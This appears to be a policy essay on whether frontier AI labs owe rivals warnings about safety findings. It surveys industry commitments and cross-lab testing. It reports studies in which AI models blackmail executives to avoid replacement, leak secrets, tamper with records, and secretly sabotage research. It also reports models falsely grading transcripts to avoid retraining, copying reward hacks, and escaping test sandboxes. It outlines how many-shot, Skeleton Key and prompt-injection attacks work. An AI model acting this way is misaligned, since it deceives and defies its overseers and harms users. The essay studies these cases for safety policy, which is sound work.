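# Obligations of AI Developers to Share Safety-Critical Findings with Rival Labs

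## The findings at issue and why rival labs share the hazard

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best-known American examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. All of them test their own models and sometimes find dangers. Because the labs build their models in much the same way, a lab that finds a danger in its own model often has reason to suspect that a competitor's model has it too. Whether the lab must then warn the competitor is partly an ethical question and partly a legal one. It is also a commercial question, because the two companies compete for customers.

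A safety-critical finding is knowledge about a model or training method that is relevant to preventing severe harm. Much of what a lab learns about its models is not safety-critical and raises no question of an obligation to share it with rivals. Safety-critical findings come in three main kinds.

A misalignment pattern is a tendency of models to act against the intentions of their developers or users. Suppose a lab asks an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) to write a program that passes a set of tests. The agent writes code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, then reports that the program works. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a misalignment pattern if the model does it regularly.

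A jailbreak class is a family of inputs that get models to ignore their safeguards, for instance by wrapping forbidden requests in role-play. A lab can often block one such input quickly, but the class contains countless others, and blocking the known ones does little to stop the rest.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable mass harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For example, on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The finding was that the models could do difficult mathematics well, not that they had malfunctioned.

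### Why models from different companies fail alike

Two models from different companies can share a flaw because their developers train them on overlapping data from the public internet, build them on the same basic design and tune them by similar methods. The design is the transformer, a type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The main tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests these similarities as possible causes of the correlated errors it found among OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of any two of the three models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data, which makes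 these figures harder to interpret.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap on a larger scale. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pair by pair, counting only the questions that both models got wrong. On average, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports more similar errors among more capable models, and finds the trend stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis in that paper suggests that replacing the transformer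 with another design may not be enough to reverse the trend. The trend matters most for frontier labs because they have the most capable models.

Models that get the same exam questions wrong do not necessarily deceive users in the same way. To find out whether they do, someone has to test models from several companies for the dangerous behaviour itself.

### Misalignment across company lines

In the best-known test of this sort, from 2025, Anthropic put 16 models, its own and those of six other developers, in the role of "Alex", an email agent at a fictional company that could read the firm's correspondence and send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, Alex learned from the emails that an executive meant to replace it that day and was having an affair. In the espionage scenario, a competitor asked for confidential defence blueprints. Anthropic varied whether the model faced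 replacement and whether the company's new strategy clashed with the model's assigned goal, such as serving American interests. It deliberately removed the honest options, so that blackmail or leaking looked like the only way for the model to reach its goal. It ran each model 100 times in each condition.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail: replacement threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement threat only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
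|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | Anthropic | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Anthropic | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% | 73% |
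| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, the only misbehaviour was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers wrote that the consistency across models was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The table supports this, and it also shows that knowing which company made a model does little to predict its behaviour. In the harshest blackmail condition, Anthropic's own models range from 10% to 96%, and OpenAI's from 15% to 80%. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed over replacement alone, but it leaked blueprints almost every time there was a goal conflict.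 A lab warning others about such a pattern would have to describe the conditions that bring it out, or the recipient might test for it, see nothing and relax.

The rates are also less reliable than they look. Anthropic's team had tuned the prompts against Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, which makes the high rates in other companies' models more striking, but a low rate may only mean that nobody searched for prompts that would suit that model. The scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company later traced the blackmail to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that it says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If that explanation is right, there is a clear way for rival labs' models to acquire the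 same flaw, since every lab trains on that text.

A newer experiment provides evidence mainly about one developer's models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent received an explicit rule against cheating and a programming problem with one faulty test that only a cheat could pass. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Five of the six models came from OpenAI, and one of them, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for about four fifths of the agents and most of the headline rates. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never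 cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. Two small open models, from Meta and Alibaba, did copy the cheat.

So Vaid's result establishes the pattern firmly across one company's models, but only patchily beyond them. The exception may not be stable either, since Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Google has seen the same behavior in its own work. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a run in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to solve 71 open problems together. After they had solved 37, one agent found an exploit in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the remaining 34.

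*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up to the blackmail study, found that some failures appear nearly everywhere while others occur mostly in one company's models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in models from six developers and ran each scenario 20 times per model. In a scenario where a company founder asks an agent to clean up evidence of a suspicious payment, DeepSeek V4 altered the records in 20 of 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in 17, and GPT-5.5 in 13; Claude Opus 4.8 did so once. By contrast, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, while eleven other models covertly intervened only once in total. Claude models, asked to grade transcripts of another AI refusing an order, often gave a false grade when told that an accurate one would lead to training that removed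 the refusal (86% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, against 1% to 14% for models from four other developers). Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these figures, partly because they had picked transcripts that touched on values Claude models tend to defend. Even so, a lab cannot assume that rivals' models share every flaw it finds. It has to assess each flaw separately, and can often only estimate how likely rivals' models are to share it.

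### Whether attacks carry over

Researchers have studied for longer whether attacks transfer between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that text strings found by automated search on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) could also break the safeguards of commercial chatbots. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, later tested more than 10,000 hostile prompts on 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models' internal representations of ordinary text were more alike, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which draws on a public attack contest, interprets the high transfer between commercial models as a sign of shared vulnerabilities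 and a risk of correlated failures.

The largest recent measurement suggests that attacks transfer more readily from well-defended models to weak ones than the other way round. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine developers. Indirect prompt injections are closely related to jailbreaks, but the attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, among the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time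 on other weak models. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. Contestants could adapt a trick from one model to the next, which may inflate the transfer, and the models are now about a year old. Still, the difference is large enough to matter for the question of warning rivals. The lab with the best-defended model has the strongest reason to think that an attack that breaks its model will break everyone else's, and a lab that finds a crude attack on a weak model has much less.

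The way Dziemian and colleagues shared the contest data fits poorly with that. They gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Under that arrangement, the attacks that beat the strongest model go to its developer but not to rival labs, which need the warning more.

There is also evidence that rival labs do not share every hazard. In 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against four leading models, looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers found hundreds against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost to an attacker of under $300. They found none against Claude Fable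 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. But the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers, records universal jailbreaks in every system its testers tried, although the expert time needed to find them has risen for some models. The labs seem to differ more in how hard a universal jailbreak is to find than in whether one exists. FAR.AI also notes that every weakness it found belongs to a known class, and that peer companies already use defences against it. In such cases the weaker lab needs the stronger lab's method, or the will to use what is already public, more than it needs a warning.

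### What makes a case for sharing strong

Five features decide how strong the case for sharing a particular finding is.

The likelihood that rivals have the problem comes first in practice, because if they don't have it there is nothing to warn them about. Labs can estimate this from the kind of evidence above, or sometimes check, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Severity is how much harm the problem could do and whether anyone could undo it. Urgency depends on how soon the harm could come and whether a rival is about to release a model or widen its use. Separability is how well a lab can separate the warning from commercially valuable methods. The last feature is the danger if the finding leaks, which writers on the subject call an information hazard, meaning a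 risk that arises from spreading true information.

A rough formula helps to see how these fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the rival's model has the flaw, *H* the harm it would do there, and *q* the extra chance of preventing that harm which the warning gives. Let *c* be what the warning lab loses commercially, *l* the chance of a leak, and *D* the damage a leak would do. Counting everybody's interests alike, sharing is worth it when

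*p* × *H* × *q* > *c* + *l* × *D*.

No lab can assign real numbers to these variables, and a company may think it is entitled to give *c* more weight than an impartial observer would, but the formula is still useful. Because *p*, *H* and *q* multiply, there is little reason to warn a rival about even a catastrophic flaw if the rival almost certainly lacks it, already knows about it, or could not act on the warning. Delay can lower *q*, since a warning that arrives after release may prevent nothing. *H* and *D* tend to rise together, so the findings that most need sharing are often the most dangerous to share.

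A lab can sometimes escape that bind by sharing only part of the finding. Most findings have three layers. The warning is a statement that a problem exists and roughly where to look. The evidence is the data showing the problem, including transcripts, failure rates and the conditions that produce the behaviour. The method is the technique that fixes it. The commercial value usually lies in the method, and the danger from a leak usually lies in the evidence, especially working jailbreaks.

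A lab can find safety failures of its own after learning only that a rival has had one. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that news led the company to review 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three incidents where Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organisations. The disclosure prompted this review even though OpenAI had supplied no tool for the search and the two failures had different causes. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software vulnerability, while Claude had used an internet connection that Anthropic and its testing partner had left open by mistake. In July Anthropic described its incidents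 as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In a later assessment, after further experiments on one of the transcripts, it called the models' actions misaligned, though within a narrow scope. If Anthropic had waited for a settled diagnosis before disclosing the incidents, other labs would have lost weeks in which to check their own logs.

### Three cases

Three imagined findings, each made by a lab with several close competitors, will serve to test the arguments.

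In case A, the lab discovers that its model has learned to deceive. When a long task goes badly, the model reports checks that it never ran. The engineers trace this to a common way of rewarding models during training and find that a small change to the reward stops the deception. Rivals probably use the same kind of reward and so have the same problem, and the harm grows as people hand agents more important work. The fix takes almost no effort to apply, gives away little about how the lab builds its models, and would hurt hardly anyone if it leaked. Real fixes are seldom so complete. When Anthropic's experimenters added a three-line instruction against the misbehaviour, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, but its espionage rate fell only from 96% to 75%.

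In case B, the lab finds a jailbreak class that defeats its safeguards against help with biological weapons, and it has no fix. Its model is the best defended on the market, so given the contest evidence, the attack probably works on other models too. Rivals who knew of it could watch for signs of its use, restrict some accounts or delay a release. But a warning precise enough to let them do that would contain most of what someone needs to carry out the attack, and every engineer who receives it could pass it on. The lab has no method to protect, so the danger of a leak matters far more than commercial loss.

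In case C, the lab finds that its unreleased model can do something dangerous that experts had thought out of reach. Even the warning layer is hazardous here, because people who learn that something is possible also learn that it is worth trying. In the parallel case of the cryptographic findings, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and named no algorithms when they went public. They had made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a third lab could do so, and Anthropic wrote in its statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Silence in case C may keep the secret only for a while, but that time could be very valuable to whoever has to prepare defences. The news is also commercially valuable, because it shows competitors how capable the leading model is.

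### Kinds of duty

A lab's duty to share any of these findings could be moral, promised or legal. A moral duty binds the lab whatever it has signed. A promised duty comes from the lab's own commitments, for example as a member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which six large AI companies share some safety and security information. A legal duty comes from a statute, regulation or enforceable contract. A lab can have any of these duties without the others. It may be morally bound to send a warning that no law requires, and it may have promised more or less than it morally owes. The law can also make some exchanges between competitors risky even when they would be good.

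It also matters whether the lab owes the duty to the public or to its rival. Suppose a haulage firm's driver finds a collapsed bridge and flags down the next lorry, which belongs to a competitor. The driver owes the warning to the people on the road, and warns the competitor's lorry in order to protect them. Similarly, most moral arguments about AI findings hold that the lab owes the duty to the public and should warn the rival because the rival controls the model. When labs make a promise to each other, however, each owes the duty to the other, and the rival itself can complain if the lab breaks it. The rival can release the lab from that promise, but it cannot waive protection that the lab owes to the public. A lab that tells a government agency, which then makes sure the danger is dealt with, may have done all that it owed the public while still breaking its word to a competitor.

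## What labs have promised to tell one another

Labs have made public promises about helping or informing their competitors since 2018, but few of these promises commit a lab to warning a rival about a particular danger. The differences in wording matter because they determine what would count as breaking each promise.

### From OpenAI's charter to the Seoul summit

The earliest and most drastic promise is in OpenAI's charter of April 2018. OpenAI undertook to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter defines this as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. A company that honoured this clause would give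 its rival much more than a warning. But OpenAI itself judges whether the rival is value-aligned and close enough, and the clause applies only when a rival is about to build such a system first, so it does not cover ordinary findings about models that both companies already sell.

The first promise to exchange information came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* includes a commitment to "work toward" sharing information, among companies and with governments, on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The only concrete requirement in this commitment was that each company set up or join a forum that could help with such sharing. Within a week, Anthropic, Google,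 Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. On a strict reading, this met the requirement before the four had shared any information. The companies limited all the commitments to models more powerful than those already on the market, and intended them to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a code of conduct, under a process they had begun at their Hiroshima summit. It asks developers to work towards responsible information sharing and incident reporting, including on evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards. The code is voluntary. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published participants' own accounts of how they follow it, so a company that falls short risks embarrassment but not a penalty.

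At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They firmly committed to publishing a safety framework. They also affirmed a commitment "to work toward information sharing", but did not specify with whom or about what. They were clearer about governments, agreeing that details too sensitive to publish should still go to trusted actors, including a company's home government.

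### What the companies' own frameworks add

A lab's safety framework sets out the dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. These frameworks mostly cover the lab's own models, and any provisions on disclosure tend to concern disclosure to governments and the public.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the clearest order of priority. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. It "may also consider" telling other outside organisations, so that they can learn from the finding and coordinate their response. These could include rival labs, but the framework does not commit Google DeepMind to telling them.

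OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, commits the company to publish test results and its reasons for deployment with each major release, redacted where needed to protect safety or intellectual property. Rivals can read these reports, but the commitment applies only to releases, so OpenAI could find a flaw in a model it decided not to release and publish nothing. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

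The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a process for disclosing vulnerabilities and incidents to other labs, subject to security and legal constraints. The process was one of the measures for Anthropic's more dangerous models, and was to cover the results of adversarial testing, national security threats and models' ability to replicate themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this list of measures with more general standards that focused on whether its own safeguards worked. The February 2026 version commits the company to regular public risk reports, and separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

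Unlike the summit texts, the frameworks now have some legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This currently does little for rivals, because no court could penalise a company for failing to do something it only said it might consider. The law may even discourage firmer clauses, since the attorney general could enforce a promise such as "we will warn other developers within 30 days".

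### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The closest thing to a mutual promise is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed in March 2025, about 20 months after the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders by then. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* divides the information that members may exchange into three categories.

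Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (corrupting the data on which a model trains). The second is threats, meaning attempts to access frontier models without authorisation or manipulate them, including information about who is behind the attempts. The third is "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, for instance through biological weapons, cyberattacks or models acting autonomously. The Forum describes the scope as narrow and restricts sharing to its members, though its 2023 mandate also mentions governments and other stakeholders.

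Of the three imagined findings introduced earlier, the jailbreak class for biological weapons (case B) clearly belongs in the first category and the unexpected dangerous capability (case C) in the third. The model that learned to deceive its users about checks it never ran (case A) fits badly. One could call deception a weakness that compromises a model's "intended functionality", a phrase the Forum uses, but every example the Forum gives for that category is an attack by an outsider. A misalignment pattern that arises in training has no obvious place unless it amounts to dangerous autonomy. The categories also cover hazards but not remedies, so a member could report the deception in full and withhold the change to the reward that fixes it, even though that fix is the most useful and least dangerous part of the finding.

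Far less is public about the terms, because the Forum announced the agreement without reproducing its text. It wrote that lawyers had helped to define "voluntary inter-firm information-sharing" and to establish legal protections. "Voluntary" could mean that members choose whether to join but must then share what they find, or that they can also decide whether to make each disclosure. The Forum's statement that the agreement is designed to "facilitate" sharing favours the second reading but does not settle the question. The Forum also did not say in the announcement whether there are deadlines, whether a member may withhold commercially valuable details, what a recipient may do with a warning, or what happens to a member that does not disclose a finding.

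The Forum's later page, *FMF Information Sharing*, gives the same three categories. It also lists a progress update from February 2026 and an issue brief from May on information sharing and incident response.

### The promises of 2026

AI developers made many new commitments during the year, most of them to governments. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted a voluntary framework under which the US government can review frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The White House did not release the terms. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked President Trump to publish them, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Whatever the terms are, the arrangement is between each company and the government, so a rival lab learns from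 it only what officials decide to pass on.

In September the heads of the labs began to talk about acting together. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the threats. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported the call for a slowdown. Such an appeal puts moral pressure on the person who makes it, but a company that endorses a common effort has not yet promised its competitors anything. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that three days after Amodei's essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with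 Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and cited the airline industry as a precedent.

That work was to produce a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Hassabis had proposed it in July, modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The three labs first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and they went ahead without it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the body's standards would cover pre-release testing, the accreditation of external auditors and incident reporting. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but it was still a plan in early December.

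Incident reporting is the part of the proposal that could become a duty to warn, but only if the reports reach other labs, and the published accounts don't specify whether they would. FINRA is not an encouraging model here, because brokers report their violations to FINRA and not to each other. FINRA also has powers that the labs' version would lack. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and FINRA can fine members or bar them from the business. Nobody has set out what powers the AI body would have, and a lab that disliked an obligation to disclose could presumably leave.

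The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, has more prominent signatories and even less to do with rivals. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president. Each company promised to build four layers of control: internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which doesn't address the safety of other companies' models.

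The Accord's only collective element is an agreement to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Labs could use these meetings to exchange warnings, but the Accord does not require them to. It also creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei called it only "a start" (reported in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

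In December the six companies agreed on deadlines for their pledges with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The five pledges remain voluntary, and none involves telling another company anything. As of early December 2026, the Forum agreement is therefore still the only arrangement among these labs whose declared purpose is to pass findings between them.

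### Whether a vague promise binds

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He may have meant only that it was not legally binding, but the phrase raises the question of whether any of these texts is morally binding.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promises bind because of the expectations they create. If someone deliberately leads others to count on an action, knowing that they want the assurance, it is wrong to let them down without their consent or a good enough reason. By this account, a lab that has promised to "work toward" sharing has a real but weak duty, because people who heard the promise could reasonably expect some effort. The lab would break its word if it forbade its engineers ever to discuss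 a jailbreak with a competitor, but probably not if it shared three findings out of ten, because nobody had grounds to expect a particular number.

The companies' commitments create some duty because the companies gained from being believed. In 2023 they offered the commitments as interim measures until regulation arrived. In 2026, by Basu's account, the Accord made industry self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures. A company cannot fairly accept lighter regulation because of its promises and then argue, as a sceptic might, that they created no duty because everyone involved knew they were public relations and no sensible listener expected anything from them. But the promises bind the company only to what its audience could reasonably have understood, which for the Accord means controls and audits on the company's own models.

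A specific enough promise does change the balance of reasons. In the rough formula given earlier, the commercial cost of sharing, *c*, counts against disclosure, and a company may feel entitled to weigh its own losses heavily. But a lab that has agreed to share jailbreaks with the other members of the Forum has already accepted that cost. It can no longer object merely that the warning helps a competitor, though it can still object that a leak would endanger the public, because it never had the right to accept that risk on the public's behalf.

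### Who can complain

A firm that breaks the Forum agreement wrongs another member, which may have shared its own findings in the belief that others would do the same. Members could release one another from their obligations by agreeing to drop a category of information or to dissolve the arrangement.

The 2023 commitments and the Accord are different because the companies gave them to a government. A government can complain if the companies break them, but it can also lose interest, and a new administration may not insist on promises made to the previous one. That would not necessarily free the companies, because they made the commitments public to win trust, and the Accord's signatories wrote of building trust "with customers and the public". People who relied on those commitments have a complaint of their own if the companies break them, and no official can waive it for them.

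The harder problem in practice is detecting a breach. Rivals cannot see when a lab withholds a finding, and the public cannot judge whether members are keeping to an agreement it has never read. The outside auditors required by the Accord will be better placed because they will be inside the companies, but their task is to assess whether a company's controls work. Someone would have to expand that task to include checking whether the company had warned anyone else.

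### Labs that have signed nothing

Even among the largest American companies, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not in the Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft are in the Forum but did not sign the Accord. Forum members have therefore not promised to send warnings to xAI, which is one of the labs with most to gain from them, since FAR.AI's testers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks against its Grok 4.5.

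A lab that has signed no agreement owes its rivals less in one sense, because it has no promise to break. But if promises were the only source of the duty to warn, a lab could avoid the duty by not signing, and even careful labs would have a reason to sign as little as possible. The people a dangerous model might harm have the same interest in a warning whether or not the lab has signed anything. So if a lab that has signed nothing must warn its rivals, or if Forum members must warn xAI, the reason must be the harm itself and how easily the lab could prevent it.

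A promise can even prevent a lab from warning others. Agreements to exchange sensitive information usually include a duty of confidence, and if the Forum's does, a member that learns of a jailbreak from another member may be barred from telling a vulnerable lab outside the Forum. It could ask the member that found the jailbreak for permission to share it, or ask that member to send the warning itself. If that member refused and the danger were grave enough, the lab would have to choose between its promise to a competitor and its duty to the public. Scanlon's account allows for breaking a promise in such a case, though the lab could expect the other members to share less with it afterwards.

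## Recorded cases of labs warning or testing one another

Labs have responded to shared hazards by warning rivals privately, testing rivals' models, and publishing their findings. News reports tend to call all three cooperation on safety. A private warning tells a rival that its models probably have a problem. It can include details too dangerous to publish, but outsiders rarely learn that anyone sent it. Testing a rival's model for the problem produces evidence about that model, but a competitor can normally test only models already on sale. A lab can publish a finding without anyone's agreement, and publication leaves a record, but attackers can read it too.

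### Two jailbreaks in 2024

The clearest cases of a company warning its rivals before publishing are from 2024. In April of that year Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which describes an attack that exploits the large amount of text a model can read at once. The attacker fills a prompt with up to 256 invented dialogues in which an AI answers harmful questions, then asks a real one. The model tends to continue the pattern. The attack worked on Anthropic's own Claude 2.0 and on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Anthropic said it had briefed other developers in confidence before publishing. It also described a defence that screens and alters prompts before the model reads them, and that cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

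In June 2024 Microsoft disclosed an attack it named Skeleton Key. Over several messages, the attacker gets the model to add to its rules instead of dropping them, so that it answers every request but attaches a warning to harmful answers. In tests that spring, Microsoft found that the attack worked on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft said it had told the other developers through the usual procedures for reporting security flaws and had added protection to the models it hosted on its Azure cloud service.

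In both cases a single company tested its competitors' models, warned them and then published. Both companies also had their own motives, since Anthropic's own model had the flaw and Microsoft sold access to several of the models whose safeguards it had bypassed. The public knows about the private warnings only from the companies that sent them, and neither said how long the recipients had to prepare. Still, several competitors could have contradicted these claims, and none is known to have done so.

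### The cross-evaluation of 2025

The fullest example of labs testing each other took place in June and July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on sale, and OpenAI used the public API to test the Claude models. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not suit the company's testing tools. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests would show what the models were inclined to do.

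The most alarming results concerned misuse. A summary of Anthropic's half, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes automated agents that held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and an investigator agent that audited each model 50 times for about 100 turns per audit. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025) adds that some requests succeeded after a few retries or a flimsy pretext, such as claiming to do research. Claude Opus 4 resisted better, though not always, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Anthropic noted that safeguards outside the model might block many of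 these requests in practice.

Every model from both companies showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models first questioned a simulated user's delusions and later endorsed them. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. All the models would also try blackmail when the incentive was strong enough, as nearly every model did in Anthropic's 16-model study. Anthropic concluded that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, although o3 wrongly refused requests in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

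OpenAI's tests of jailbreak resistance used 60 questions on forbidden subjects, each disguised in about 20 ways, such as by translating it or adding distracting instructions. Both companies' reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, did well. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff reviewed the errors and attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automatic grader. The Claude models were weakest against harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to these requests, while o3 mostly resisted them.

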